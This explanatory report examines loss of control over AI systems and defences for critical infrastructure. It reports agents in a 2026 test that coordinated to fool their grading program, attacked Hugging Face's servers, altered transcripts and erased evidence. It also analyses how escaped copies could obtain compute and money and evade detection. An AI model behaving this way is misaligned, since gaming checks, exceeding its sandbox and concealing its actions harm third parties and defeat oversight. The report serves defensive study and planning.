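The main burdens of switching to zero trust are time and disruption. Google took several years to put the basics of its system in place, even with strong support from its leaders and far more engineers than most companies have. NIST expects most organisations to run a mixture of zero trust and perimeter defence. Water and power companies have a harder task because much of their equipment is old and they replace it slowly. The Australian Signals Directorate also blames long engineering contracts written without security in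 mind. A controller that cannot check a password will need a gateway in front of it.

Zero trust is much easier to adopt on paper than in practice. In a survey published in 2024 by the research firm Gartner, 63% of organisations said they had fully or partly adopted it. Most of these said it covered half or less of their systems and expected it to reduce their overall risk by a quarter or less. Greenberg reports that before NotPetya, Maersk had approved and funded a plan to improve its security, including better segmentation, but senior managers' bonuses did not depend on it and the work never got far.

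Even Microsoft, which had followed the doctrine since 2009, failed to notice in 2023 that intruders were reading senior American officials' email through its systems. The State Department discovered the intrusion with an alarm its own staff had designed. The alarm relied on detailed activity records that the department had paid Microsoft extra for and that many other customers did not have. A US government review board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate.

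## AI systems that could not be recalled, and the evidence so far

Every computer intrusion described so far had people behind it, whom a government could arrest, threaten or bargain with. If an AI system were running outside anyone's control, defenders would have nobody to pressure. By the end of November 2026 there was no public record of such a system, although several AI systems had broken out of tests and attacked real organisations.

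### What counts as loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) draws on more than 100 experts to summarise what scientists know about general-purpose AI. It defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". A system that ignores its instructions doesn't meet this definition if its operator can easily switch it off. According to ASIS International, an association of security managers, the experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control is, and some called it implausible.

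Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that governments need emergency plans for cases where regaining control of an AI system would be "extremely costly" but still possible. Where regaining control is impossible, a plan for afterwards is useless, so the only sensible spending is on making critical systems harder to attack beforehand.

Other definitions are broader. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) sorts events by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. Its mildest category, deviation, covers minor harm, and its most severe covers only human extinction. A population of AI systems that did great damage and was difficult to contain would fall in between. A US bill of September 2025, described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, would count any system behaving contrary to human instructions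 as a loss of control. Loss of control has already happened many times by that standard, but it has not happened by the definition in the international report.

### Three situations that headlines confuse

The first is the release of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model, and once people have downloaded the file, the developer can't withdraw it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that users can quickly and cheaply remove the safeguards from such models. It put the best freely available models only four to eight months behind the best closed ones. But releasing weights is not in itself loss of control, because each running copy still has an operator, and people and companies can still prevent many harmful uses.

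In the second situation, AI agents (systems that carry out a series of actions with little supervision) break out of a test and then stop or are shut down. In the third, copies of a model keep themselves running and spread without an operator. They would be uncontained AI if they did this in more places than anyone could find.

Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, similarly distinguishes breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. On 9 October 2026, he wrote that the first two had happened and that the other two were hypothetical but "perhaps nearby". Of the four, full escape is the one that could lead to uncontained AI.

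### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented breakout began on 8 July 2026, when OpenAI ran hacking tests on tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Mistakes in the test made some of the tasks impossible. Agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some found a way to exchange messages.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research to reconstruct what followed (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 1,200 agents used the main message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. These agents were at most about 6% of those launched, but they were enough to organise joint projects, most of them aimed at fooling the program that marked the tests. On 11 July these projects led to an attack by about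 700 agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

METR concluded that the agents were mainly seeking information about how the marking program worked. The attack was unnecessary, because within hours of first making contact, the agents had found a way to produce answers that would have passed. But in their written reasoning, they assumed the program would check how they had obtained those answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check.

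The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and exposed a limited amount of private data, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. OpenAI said the attack had not affected customers' data or interrupted the service. It wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models had been running with reduced safeguards and that an internal research model had driven most of the activity. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often a released product would do the same.

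Accounts differ on what ended the attack. Bloch (2026) credits Hugging Face's security team with detecting and stopping it. METR found that activity wound down after a large share of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, but could not establish why so many ended at once. Both may have contributed. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not notice unusual activity on its own side until 19 July, about a week after the agents' activity wound down.

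METR's account has gaps. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, though the agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version, although METR said that it had removed nothing else important to the conclusions. Agents had also altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated.

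In Homeland Security News Wire's *The ‘War Games’ Problem*, a law scholar objects that such agents were never beyond their makers' control, because software tries every route to its goal unless it is given firm limits, and the makers could have set them. This is a fair criticism of the headlines, since the agents ran on OpenAI's computers and stopped when their runs ended. But OpenAI found out about the attack too late to intervene.

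### Other breakouts in 2026

More cases followed within weeks. In August the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that agents it was testing, which used models from OpenAI and Anthropic, had acted against real people and organisations. Fortune (2026) reports that some created fake profiles, attacked service providers and erased the evidence. According to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, they also tried to trick people into adding harmful code to a public software project. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that in September OpenAI disclosed six more instances of unexpected or concerning behaviour.

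A total count of these cases is misleading because they had different causes. On 30 November, Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, sorted the year's headlines into four groups: agents that exploited weaknesses in their containment, tests that people had set up wrongly, a failure in how a computer trusted an agent's work, and a controlled study using a decoy. None of the four involves copies that sustain themselves. The cases are good evidence that agents will sometimes attack targets nobody gave them, as agents did together in July, but much weaker evidence that an agent could survive without its developer's computers.

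### What self-sustaining copies would need

A population of AI systems outside anyone's control would need four things, and defenders could deny some of them more easily than others.

| Requirement | Why a copy needs it | What defenders could do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Without the file there is nothing to run | Guard the weights of closed models; nothing for models already released |
| Computing power | A large model needs powerful machines | Check who rents them and look for unexplained use |
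| Money | Rented machines cost money every hour | Freeze accounts and block suspicious payments |
| Concealment | Owners will shut down copies they find | Keep activity records where an intruder can't change them |

Computing power is probably the best thing to target once a copy of an AI has escaped. Criminals have long run botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that obey one controller. Botnets cost little because simple programs run on almost any device. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, that an AI swarm needs both models and computing power, which he called "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". If the swarm used a commercial model, the company selling access could cut it off. If it used a freely available model, it would still have to pay for machines.

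If one copy of an AI system needed machines that rent for $10 an hour, running 700 copies would cost about $168,000 a day, or $61 million a year. Using stolen computing power would avoid this cost, but the owner might notice that someone else was using the machines.

An AI system that could not be recalled may be able to obtain money more easily than expected. The UK AI Security Institute examined more than 1,000 tools that connect AI agents to financial services and found that new ones increasingly let agents act on their own, including by transferring assets. Banks can still block a payment, but a payment no longer looks suspicious just because it is automated.

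Whether a population grows depends on how many new copies each one sets up before somebody finds it:

**new copies per copy = days before discovery ÷ days needed to set up another copy**

Suppose a copy takes 30 days to set up another. If owners found copies after 14 days, the median for the human intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, each copy would make an average of 0.47 new ones and the population would shrink. After nine generations, 1,000 copies would be down to about one. If discovery took 122 days, Mandiant's median for espionage, each copy would make about four new ones, and ten copies would become more than 2,700 in four generations. The longer figure is more relevant because a system trying to stay hidden would resemble a spy more than a ransomware gang. Growth would slow as suitable machines ran out.

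### Tests of replication skills

The UK AI Security Institute has used a set of tests called RepliBench to measure whether models have the skills to copy themselves. The tests cover obtaining weights and computing power, copying a model onto new machines and keeping access to those machines. One task is to pass the identity checks required for financial services. On 11 of the 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

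These results come from simplified tasks in closed environments, often with imitation banks and cloud companies. The models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto machines and stay there. The Institute judged that the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it found no evidence of models trying to replicate without being prompted to.

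The tests also measure each skill separately. A model that fails all of them probably can't replicate, but the UK AI Security Institute points out that one that passes them all might still fail to do everything in sequence. If a model had a 60% chance of completing each of four stages, independently of the others, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. If its chance at the last stage were 5% instead, it would complete all four about 1% of the time.

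A low success rate is less reassuring when many agents can try. Twenty independent attempts would have a 94% chance of at least one success in the first example and about 20% in the second. Real attempts would not be fully independent. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, which would lower these chances, but the July agents also shared what they learned, which could raise them.

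The published figures stop at models released by October 2025, before the models that took part in the 2026 incidents, so they are out of date as a measure of what the best models can do. The need for newer figures is more urgent because freely available models follow closely behind closed ones. If the gap is still four to eight months, any replication skill that appears in a closed model will, within a year, also be in a freely available file that nobody can recall.

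### Could defenders hunt them down?

The argument that a spreading AI system could still be recalled starts from physical limits. Gruetzemacher lists five things an AI system would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. People control all of these today and could shut parts of them down. A running copy also uses electricity and sends traffic, which searchers can look for. Most of the security specialists Sabin interviewed doubted that the whole internet could be taken over, partly because it consists of so many different networks and technologies.

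That variety would also hinder the search, because a team looking for copies would have to work across the same networks, in countries that may not cooperate. Gruetzemacher notes that a response would require either international coordination or action inside other countries without their consent.

Dormant copies are even harder to find, because a stored file uses no computing power and sends no traffic. Gruetzemacher warns that a system might leave dormant copies on many devices and restart when the emergency measures end. If there were 100 dormant copies and searchers had a 99% chance of finding each one, the chance of missing at least one would still be 63%. If a model's weights are public, even a perfect search would not be enough, because somebody could download the file and run it again.

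Governments may also avoid the measures that would work because of the harm they would do. Gruetzemacher's most severe category includes shutting down power and production, which could cut off food, medicine and life support. A government would hesitate to do that on uncertain evidence, and the copies would have more time to spread while it waited.

Defenders could probably keep such a population small as long as capable models need expensive machines, but they would have much more trouble proving that they had removed it. The advantage from expensive hardware may not last. The UK AI Security Institute finds that the cost of developing a system with any given ability has fallen quickly, and if running costs fall in the same way, copies could survive on cheaper machines that nobody watches closely.

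### Amodei's forecast of a persistent botnet

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the AI industry to slow down. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* quotes the essay's passage about Hugging Face at length. Amodei wrote that he worried a similar swarm could, in 6 to 12 months, be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

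Amodei's conditional forecast concerns what a more capable swarm could do if it were as badly aligned as the July agents, meaning that it pursued goals its developers did not intend. Some coverage made the forecast sound firmer. IBTimes UK left out "worry" when it quoted the sentence, and Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, shortened the period to half a year in his opening paragraph. Amodei's window runs from March to September 2027, so events up to the end of 2026 could not have proved him wrong.

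Sabin found that Amodei had given few details of how a takeover would happen. Greg Notch, of the security company Expel, called the idea "far-fetched" and complained that people can assert any plot if they don't have to show their reasoning. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026) reports that critics had dismissed earlier warnings as hype. Amodei runs a company that benefits when people think AI is powerful, but he was also proposing limits on that company.

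The critics have the better argument about a threat to the entire internet, but the evidence for a smaller disaster is stronger. Rahul Madduluri, of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that a swarm could have a global effect by compromising only a few widely used software providers, and that persistent swarms could already cause billions of dollars in damage. Neither outcome would require a swarm that is impossible to remove, so persistence is the least supported part of the forecast.

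### The November outages

In November 2026, technical failures disrupted Microsoft, United Airlines, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration, which manages American air traffic. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, told Fox News that an unnamed contact in the technology industry thought "SI", or superintelligence, could be responsible. IBTimes UK reports that Mullin also said he was 98% certain the incidents were not cyberattacks and described them as unrelated.

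Investigators found ordinary causes. The FAA's trouble was linked to a router installation, JPMorgan Chase reported a software bug, and Microsoft blamed a shortage of network capacity. Neither officials nor the companies reported any evidence of malicious AI.

Several outages in one month are poor evidence of an attack, because chance alone can produce them. If large American organisations had an average of two such outages a month, four or more would occur by chance in one or two months of an average year.

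An ordinary explanation for an outage would be less reassuring if people already had good reason to suspect uncontained AI. Suppose investigators find a technical fault in 95% of accidental outages, and wrongly blame a fault for 30% of the outages that an AI system caused. If they initially thought there was a 1% chance that AI was responsible, finding a fault would lower it to 0.3%. If they started at 20%, the same finding would leave a 7% chance, which might be too high for a hospital or a power company to ignore.

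A false alarm could lead a government to shut down networks that people depend on, while false reassurance would give a real population of AI systems time to grow. Gruetzemacher's plan doesn't solve this problem, because it leaves others to detect and confirm an incident. The Institute for Security and Technology proposes warning levels from 0 to 5, but the Hugging Face incident is hard to place on that scale. It began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1, yet it included deliberate concealment and harm to a real company, which are signs of level 4.

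Investigators could reconstruct the July attack only because the agents' messages and reasoning were stored on OpenAI's computers. An escaped copy would leave no such records with its developer. The owner of a hijacked machine might notice unexplained activity but be unable to tell whether a person or an AI system caused it. Failing to find a copy running without an operator would not rule out an escape, though finding one verified copy would prove it.

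## How critical systems could be defended against uncontained AI

If searchers could not find every copy of an escaped AI system, people would have to defend what matters most, as conservationists do where they cannot eradicate rats. Water, power, food and hospitals would come first. Nobody has yet had to do this, so the evidence consists of proposals, a few exercises and what engineers know about ordinary attacks.

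### Moving cases from impossible to costly

In his May 2026 framework, Gruetzemacher argues that work done in advance could make regaining control costly rather than impossible in some cases. This is the main aim of what he calls resilience. He wants experts to list every condition necessary for people to regain control, and engineers to make sure that each one is met.

One proposal is to make each robot depend on regular cryptographic authorisation from a centre that people control, with the check built into its hardware so that no software could override it. A chip in the robot could hold a key that recognises valid signatures but cannot produce them. Staff would sign a new 24-hour permit every day, and the chip would cut power to the motors if the permit ran out. If staff stopped signing, hijacked robots would keep moving for 12 hours on average, assuming renewals were spread evenly through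 the day. One-hour permits would stop them sooner, but a two-hour fault at the signing centre would then stop every robot, including those that hospitals relied on.

His other example is electricity. Large power plants and grids would keep hand-operated shutdown controls that no computer command can bypass. Restarting would take two people, each proving their identity in person. An AI system that had taken over the grid's software then could not keep its own machines running or switch them back on.

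The same idea could apply to the chips that run AI. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security for chips that work only with a valid licence. Countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate to ensure that all the most advanced chips had this lock, and the proposal would not affect ordinary chips already in use.

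Robots are a better place to start, because most have not been built yet. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) warns that a single software update could put millions of robots under an attacker's control. It suggests that robots should take updates only by cable at authorised charging stations and ignore wireless signals from anyone except authorised controllers. Each robot should also have only the strength, sensors and computing power its job requires, so that a hijacked vacuum cleaner, for example, could do little harm. The paper admits that such limits usually involve a trade-off, because the abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it useful.

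Gruetzemacher's examples depend on the weakly supported assumption that systems considered secure today would also resist a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. He takes this assumption from researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, who present it as a hypothesis. He is also unsure which organisation could manage the whole effort.

### Surviving an emergency shutdown

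Gruetzemacher's second aim is to help society survive its own emergency measures, so that officials hesitate less before ordering them. He would start with food, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe, though no government has acted on their work. He also lists medical supplies, backup power, and gas for cold countries in winter.

Suppose a shutdown would cost $100 billion and, if the threat were real, would prevent $1 trillion of damage. Officials should order it only if they think the chance of a real threat is above 10%. If food stocks and backups cut the cost to $20 billion, the threshold falls to 2%, so officials can act on weaker evidence, while there are fewer copies of the AI to deal with. But they would also order more unnecessary shutdowns. When the chance of a real threat is just 2%, 49 in 50 shutdowns would be unnecessary.

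Stocks and backups would also help after a storm or an ordinary cyberattack, so they are worth having even if no AI system ever escapes. Deterrence is a poor reason to pay for them, although Gruetzemacher also hopes that good preparation would deter an AI system from trying to take control. Deterrence works only on an opponent that weighs the risks sensibly, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had no need to attack it.

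### Limits that no intelligence escapes

The RAND paper *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards* (Vermeer and Heitzenrater, 2025) argues that defenders don't have to outthink a superintelligence, because it would still be subject to the limits of computation, information and physics. It proposes building defences on those limits with the four standard components of security engineering. The last column applies each component to a valve that engineers control remotely.

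| Component | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A precise account of what the attacker can do | The attacker can read and change every message but cannot enter the building |
| Primitive | A building block based on mathematics or physics | A secret key too long to guess |
| Protocol | Rules for combining the building blocks | The valve obeys only commands with a valid code and a new serial number |
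| Practice | Real-world rules that keep the protocol usable | Two employees replace the key by hand every month |

A secret key can help protect a system because an attacker's computing power is limited. A common type of key has 256 binary digits, which gives 2 to the power 256 possible keys. A billion computers, each testing a billion billion keys a second, would need more than 10 to the power 42 years to try half of them. *Governable AI* (2025) argues that even an infinitely intelligent AI could do no better than try every key, provided that the mathematical assumptions hold and nobody leaks the key. Those assumptions are big ones, because nobody has proved that codes that use such keys have no shortcut, and a big enough quantum computer would break some of the codes in use today.

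Vermeer and Heitzenrater tell a story about Alice and Bob, who want to exchange a message that an AI called AIvan is trying to read. When AIvan can find keys stored on a computer, they move the keys offline. As it becomes more capable, they shield their equipment to keep stray signals from escaping and switch to codes designed to resist quantum computers. Finally, they assume AIvan can invent new physics, and they use a one-time pad.

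A one-time pad is a string of random letters, the same length as the message, that the sender and recipient share and use only once. Suppose Alice uses a four-letter pad to encrypt OPEN as QXVB. A different pad would turn SHUT into QXVB, and the same is true of all 456,976 four-letter combinations. An AI that intercepts QXVB cannot tell which one Alice encrypted, however clever it is, because QXVB doesn't contain that information.

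But the pad alone would not protect a valve. If AIvan already knew that the message was OPEN, it could work out the four random letters and replace QXVB with the code for SHUT. The protocol therefore also needs a way to prove who sent the command. Most real failures happen in protocols and practices, and even a perfect primitive like the pad is of little use if the protocol is careless.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater expect each layer of defence to take up the attacker's time, computing power or energy, and to raise the chance that somebody notices, though they do not claim that any defence would be perfect.

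### Objections and replies

Many of these barriers already fail against human attackers. Stuxnet reached a plant that had no internet connection, and a shielded room blocks signals only while its door is shut. Vermeer and Heitzenrater's approach relies on several layers. If three barriers each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, only one attack in 1,000 gets through all three. More will get through if the barriers share a weakness. For example, if one contractor can open all three, an attacker only has to deceive that contractor.

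Persuading people may be the easiest way for an uncontained AI to get into a critical system. In the early 2000s the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI in typed conversations, and some of the people guarding him agreed to let him out. He kept the transcripts private, so others can't judge how he did it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that persuasion is never certain to work and that every attempt risks exposure. They also suggest dividing a secret among several people.

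Suppose five employees each hold part of a key, any three parts can rebuild it, and an AI system has a 10% chance of persuading each of them. Its chance of getting the key is 0.9%, compared with 10% if one person held it. But if a single forged emergency order also has a 5% chance of convincing all five, the total rises to nearly 6%. Dividing a key helps most when the holders work in different places and check orders in different ways.

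Replacing equipment is also slow. If a utility replaces a twentieth of its controllers each year, 90% of the old ones will still be in use after two years. Gruetzemacher would begin with the easiest improvements, and Vermeer and colleagues want rules for robots set while designs are still easy to change. Both are good approaches for new equipment, but the realistic options for old equipment are to disconnect it, add simple mechanical protection and keep staff who can run it by hand.

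In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares raise the more basic objection that people would lose any contest with a superintelligence, so the only safe course is not to build one. This is hard to answer because a security proof covers only the attacks in its threat model. An AI system that could not open a protected valve might attack something nobody had thought to defend.

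Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that a superintelligence would be an extraordinarily capable attacker but would still have limits. They are right about that, but no one can show that those limits would protect everything people need to survive, and no experiment can settle the dispute. The dispute matters less for the next few years, because an AI system far short of superintelligence could spread beyond recall. Good locks and manual controls would be worth having against such a system even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence.

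### RAND's exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that RAND ran in 2025 to test how American officials might respond to uncontained AI. Participants played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later, the advisers learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had caused the attack, were spreading worldwide and had begun taking over factories.

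The participants first asked who was behind the attack, because the best responses to different attackers were incompatible. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan, but if it was a rogue AI system, they needed China's help to lock down networks. They found some steps that made sense in every case, including strengthening defences around critical infrastructure, isolating suspect data centres, and planning how to disable dangerous robots.

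Participants also discovered that the government had no detailed response plan and little ability to shut down selected systems, most of which belong to private companies. They did not know which infrastructure was most at risk, so they fell back on an official list of sectors. They wanted backups for finance, food and healthcare. One group realised that the AI system had probably compromised the telephone and internet connections they would use to organise a response.

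The exercises show what informed people would look for in a crisis, but not what would work or how likely such a crisis is, since the designers wrote the spread into the scenario. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and 11 of those took part in the same session. But the gap in planning exists regardless of who noticed it, and most of the steps that made sense against every attacker are forms of asset-based protection.

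### An illustration: a regional water utility

An imaginary water utility supplies 200,000 people with 50 million litres a day. Every figure for it is an assumption. AI systems that nobody controls have been breaking into other utilities, so its managers decide to run it on its own until the danger is clearer.

**Essential function.** Water managers start by working out the minimum they must supply. At 60 litres per person, households need 12 million litres a day. Hospitals and clinics need 2 million, and another 10 million leaks from the pipes. The total is 24 million litres, just under half the normal supply. Managers can cut off large factories, but they can only ask households to use less. If people carry on using 150 litres each, the total will be 42 million.

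Engineers disconnect the control network from the office computers, suppliers and remote logins, as official guidance recommends. The remaining ways in are staff, memory sticks and replacement parts. Each pumping station runs on its own controls, so a compromised controller at one station cannot send commands to the others.

**Staffing and manual operation.** Running the system by hand takes five people at all times: two at the treatment works, two driving between pumping stations, and one testing the water. That is 840 hours of work a week, or 21 people working 40 hours each. Allowing for a fifth to be absent, the utility needs 27. Only 14 of its employees have ever run the plant by hand, so each would have to work 60 hours a week, which they might manage for three weeks if nobody fell ill. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI risks to critical infrastructure, recommends regular exercises in running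 with some systems disabled. The utility would discover its shortage of operators during such an exercise, rather than in an emergency.

**Stocks and spare parts.** The utility can run alone only until the first essential resource runs out:

| Resource | Amount held | How long it lasts at 24 million litres a day |
|---|---|---|
| Diesel for generators, if the power grid fails | 5 days' supply | 5 days |
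| Staff who can run the plant by hand | 14 people | 3 weeks |
| Coagulant, which clumps dirt together for the filters | 20 days' normal use | 6 weeks |
| Disinfectant | 30 days' normal use | 9 weeks |
| Spare pump motors | 2 | 12% chance of needing a third within 6 weeks |

The figure for motors assumes ten essential pumps, each with a 2% chance of failing in any week.

The utility could run alone for three weeks, or for five days if the grid also failed. Doubling its stock of disinfectant would not add any time. Training 13 more people would extend the three weeks to six, when the coagulant would run out. To last the three months recommended in Australian guidance, it would also need about 44 days' normal use of both chemicals. With two spare motors, the chance of needing another within three months would be 48%, while five spares would cut it to 5%. Holding enough diesel for three months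 would be much harder, so the managers should agree in advance with a local supplier on deliveries that they can arrange on paper.

**Trusted software updates.** The utility keeps offline copies of the software for every controller and a printed list of their digital fingerprints, short codes that change if anyone alters the software. Staff don't rely on a manufacturer's signature alone to verify an update, because an intruder may have compromised the manufacturer. They also compare the update's fingerprint with one that another utility received separately, test the update on a spare controller, and run it at one pumping station for a week before installing it elsewhere. Most updates can wait, since a flaw is harder to exploit on a machine that nothing outside can reach.

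An intruder may have entered a water plant's control system before it was disconnected, and may be falsifying the control-room screens. Staff therefore compare the screens with mechanical gauges and test the disinfectant level by hand every four hours. If treated water takes six hours to reach the first home, they have at least two hours to close the outlet after a bad result. Engineers can reduce the danger further by installing a dosing pump too small to deliver a harmful amount.

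### Where assume breach falls short

Much of this plan follows the assume-breach doctrine. But the doctrine presumes that defenders can eventually get the intruder out. A utility could wipe and rebuild its own computers, but copies of the AI system would still be running elsewhere and could break in again. A simple formula gives the result:

**share of time compromised = days to find and remove an intruder ÷ (clean days between breaches + days to find and remove an intruder)**

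Suppose a network stays clean for 60 days on average, and staff then take 14 days to find the intruder and 6 to rebuild. The network is compromised a quarter of the time. If staff can find the intruder in two days and rebuild in one, that falls to about 5% of the time. It cannot fall to zero while the AI population outside the network survives. An office might tolerate a compromised email system for 5% of the year, but a water company could not tolerate a poisoned supply for even a day. Preventing anything that must never happen therefore requires a physical limit, such as the small dosing pump.

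Eviction would be just as hard on a national scale, since dormant copies could restart once emergency measures ended. Replacing the affected computers and networks would give almost complete confidence that the AI was gone, but Gruetzemacher doubts that any government would do it unless the damage were already extreme. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) add in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the risk.

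The doctrine also assumes that defenders can trust their own tools. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that provable security usually depends on some part of the system that an attacker cannot tamper with. For systems built from AI agents, it is unclear what that part would be. *Governable AI* suggests using a chip that measures a computer's software and can reveal unauthorised changes, although the chip cannot show that the software was safe in the first place.

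At the water utility, the trusted parts can be a mechanical gauge, a chemical test and a printed manual. A bank has no equivalent of a gauge, so it would depend much more on special chips and on the people who look after its offline copies.

### Using AI for defence

People cannot monitor every network as fast as software can attack it, so defenders will want AI systems too. In all four RAND exercises, some participants argued that only AI could keep up with attacks by AI. Early results are mixed. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its automated monitoring on 40 simulated attacks in ten trials. The monitor caught eight of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time.

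If the monitor had an independent 50% chance of catching any attack in each trial, its chance of missing a given attack in all ten trials would be 1 in 1,024. It missed half of the attacks all ten times, which means it has consistent blind spots. Running the same monitor again would therefore help little, and a different kind of monitor would help more.

OpenAI has an AI monitor that alerts staff to dangerous behaviour by its agents. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Stopping by default is sensible, and Gruetzemacher recommends the same principle for automatic cut-offs. OpenAI says the system would have raised the alarm more than a day before its agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI designed the system after studying that incident, so this is a weak test of how the system would handle a new one. Such monitors also cover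 only a company's own agents, so they would not detect a copy running on somebody else's computers.

Gruetzemacher takes a bolder proposal from Vermeer, which is to use an AI system that hunts and destroys rogue ones. Gruetzemacher thinks it would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target. It could therefore become a lasting problem itself, like the stoats that settlers released in New Zealand to control rabbits, which the country is still trying to get rid of.

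*SoK* recommends limiting the authority of AI in critical systems and ensuring that people can observe what it does, reverse its actions and take over. At the water utility, an AI system could flag a strange pressure reading but would have no way to open a valve. The utility should also know which of its suppliers use the same AI model. *The Invisible Backbone*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that only a few companies build the models other sectors depend on, so a flaw in one model can spread to everything built on it.

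### Early access for defenders

AI can also find flaws before attackers do. ARI cites Anthropic's claim that its Claude Mythos Preview model found thousands of serious software flaws, whereas models a year earlier were finding fewer than 100. Contractors were still checking the reports when Anthropic made the claim. The same ability would help attackers, which is the argument for letting defenders use such a model before its general release.

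The head start would be short, because freely available models are probably months behind the best closed ones. Suppose a model finds 1,000 flaws in equipment that utilities use, and manufacturers fix 150 a month, or 900 in six months. A utility that has installed only half of those fixes still has 550 open flaws, and attackers can study the published fixes to learn where to look.

Early access is therefore most useful to software makers and to organisations that can install fixes quickly. Developers should prioritise manufacturers of widely used control equipment, because one fix to their products can protect thousands of sites. But each organisation given access is another place the model could leak from, so developers have a reason to keep the group small.

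### Who would be left outside

Small operators would be the easiest to overlook. Keeping one person on site around the clock takes at least 4.2 full-time employees, since a week has 168 hours and each employee works about 40. A town with only two people to run its waterworks cannot run it by hand for long, even with a good plan. The town is also unlikely to have anyone who could use an advanced AI model to look for flaws in its systems.

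*SoK* calls for international help so that operators with fewer resources can use AI securely. RAND suggests building resilience locally as well as nationally, following the example of civil defence. Neighbouring utilities could share trained crews, spare motors and a laboratory, much as fire brigades help each other, although this would work less well if they were all in trouble at once.

Some people would not get enough water even where the utility kept running. Someone on home kidney dialysis can need well over 100 litres for one session, more than the 60 litres a day in the illustration. England's shielding programme showed how long it can take to find such people after an emergency has begun. The utility should have their names and addresses on paper, and a tanker ready to reach them.
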